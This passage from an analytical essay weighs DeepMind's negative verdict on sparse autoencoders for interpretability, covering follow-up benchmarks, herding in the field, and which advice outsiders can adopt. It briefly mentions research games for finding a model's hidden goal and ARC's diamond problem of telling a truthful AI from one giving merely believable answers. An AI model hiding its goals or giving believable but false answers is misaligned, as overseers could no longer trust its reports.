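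Anthropic also kept using related tools. At about the time of the verdict, it published a large study that used transcoders, which the verdict had also covered, to trace how one of its models reached its answers. The researchers separately tracked any part of an activation that the transcoders failed to account for, so that they could see when it mattered. Garriga-Alonso regards this as a good way to learn from imperfect SAEs.

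*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) is the clearest attempt to reverse one of the negative results. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that SAEs had done badly in *AxBench* partly because automatic systems had labelled the features poorly. They matched features to the tags that people had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and tuned the strength of each feature separately. SAEs then performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute. Prompting, the simplest method, still did better.

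This is good evidence that Wu and colleagues had underrated SAEs. It is weaker evidence that SAEs are useful for steering, because Jørgensen and Hansen discarded features that barely affected the model's output and kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels. A practitioner usually starts with a particular concept, and the SAE may not have a good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs labelled examples, and anyone who has those can train a probe or a steering method directly.

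Other work in 2026 made the case against current SAEs stronger. Korznikov and colleagues, none of whom had signed DeepMind's verdict, built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of SAE on them. In the more realistic of their two settings, the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of the four kinds recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth recovered 43%. The researchers then trained SAEs on real language models while holding some parts at or near random starting values. These crippled SAEs scored nearly as well as normal ones:

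| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Normal SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| How easily people or models can interpret the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Either normal SAEs learn much less than their scores suggest, or the tests are too easy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six standard measures of SAE quality and found that the tests are a good part of the problem. On two of the measures, an SAE's score could get worse with more training, and most could not reliably tell similar SAEs apart. These results support the team's complaint that researchers had spent too long chasing scores, since small improvements in some of these scores may have been noise.

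The 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues provided the most reliable measure. Smith and colleagues had hoped that a failed comparison would at least leave a way to measure later progress, and these tasks provide one. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) already reports scores on all 113. An outsider who thinks DeepMind gave up too early can therefore watch for a new SAE that beats a linear probe on them.

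### Deference or herding

The verdict met some of the conditions for deference, but the team had little private evidence, since it had published its main results and the other papers were public. Its members had a year's experience of trying to make SAEs work and had probably seen failures that never reached a paper. But they disagreed about the central experiment, which suggests that this experience didn't settle the matter even for them. An outsider with time to read the papers should have relied mainly on those and treated the team's opinion as that of an experienced analyst.

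The team's likely biases mostly pushed against the verdict. Its members had developed a popular kind of SAE, released a large public collection of them, and seen other people build on both. But they could move to new projects inside a large company without losing their jobs, and the forum's moderators promoted the post to readers partly because it reported negative results. The admission was therefore only mildly against their interests.

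Whether the verdict applied to an outsider's own version of the approach depended on what they wanted from SAEs. It applied to anyone who wanted a complete list of a model's concepts, but mostly not to Marks, who wanted help with cases like ARC's diamond problem. In those cases, no available data can distinguish an AI that gives the true answer from one that gives the answer people would believe. A linear probe needs labelled examples that tell the two apart, so its success at detecting harmful requests is only weak evidence that it would help with this problem.

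The field also showed signs of herding. Garriga-Alonso describes the DeepMind post as the apparent turning point, after which people told him that SAEs didn't work and implied that he should work on something else. He calls this an overcorrection. His account is one researcher's impression, and he is openly hopeful about SAEs, although they had never helped his own research. But "SAEs don't work" is a much stronger claim than the team had made, and people who repeated it were probably passing on the verdict rather than reporting their own results. Some may have taken up SAEs because Nanda was enthusiastic and dropped them because he was disappointed.

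Herd behavior doesn't fully explain the move away from SAEs, however. Wu and colleagues reached their negative result without DeepMind's involvement, and Apollo seems to have done the same. Lee Sharkey's research group had given up on SAEs for theoretical reasons and begun to break down a network's weights instead of its activations. Even these decisions were not completely independent, since Sharkey and Nanda co-authored a paper on the limits of SAEs. The later findings of Korznikov and colleagues also suggest that the field had moved in roughly the right direction, if a little too far.

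### Which parts to adopt

The practical advice was the safest part of the verdict to follow. It was that anyone who can name the concept they want to detect or change, and has examples of it, should first try a prompt, a linear probe or a simple steering method. The four negative results support this, and Jørgensen and Hansen only narrowed the gap between SAEs and the simpler methods. A researcher who ignored the advice and built an SAE detector for such a task would probably have wasted some months.

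Outsiders were also right to stop expecting the SAEs of 2025 to give a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts. The team's evidence for this was suggestive, and the artificial test in 2026 made it considerably stronger. But the verdict concerned SAEs in their current form. The one kind of SAE that recovered 43% of the features in that test recovered 99.9% in an easier version, so design matters a great deal. Someone with a new design therefore has more reason to continue than someone refining an old one.

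Outsiders should be more careful with the verdict's consoling claim that SAEs are good for discovering things nobody was looking for. The team had built SAEs and might want to keep a use for them, and fewer people have tested this claim against alternatives. Marks reported that ordinary semantic search was a strong competitor in a game in which researchers looked for a model's hidden goal. A commenter who had moved away from the view that SAEs find a model's true concepts thought it unclear whether SAEs suggest better ideas than methods that never look inside the model. The question-mark feature supports the claim, but it is one example, and reading the data might have revealed the same thing.

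The verdict's weakest guidance for outsiders was its suggestion that the field had invested too much in SAEs. The team offered this as speculation, without counting the people working on SAEs or estimating what they would otherwise have done. Moving to other work was also easier for DeepMind than for most groups, because its researchers can study the internals of Google's most advanced models. A university researcher with a few graphics processors and a good idea for fixing SAEs could accept all the team's findings and still reasonably continue.
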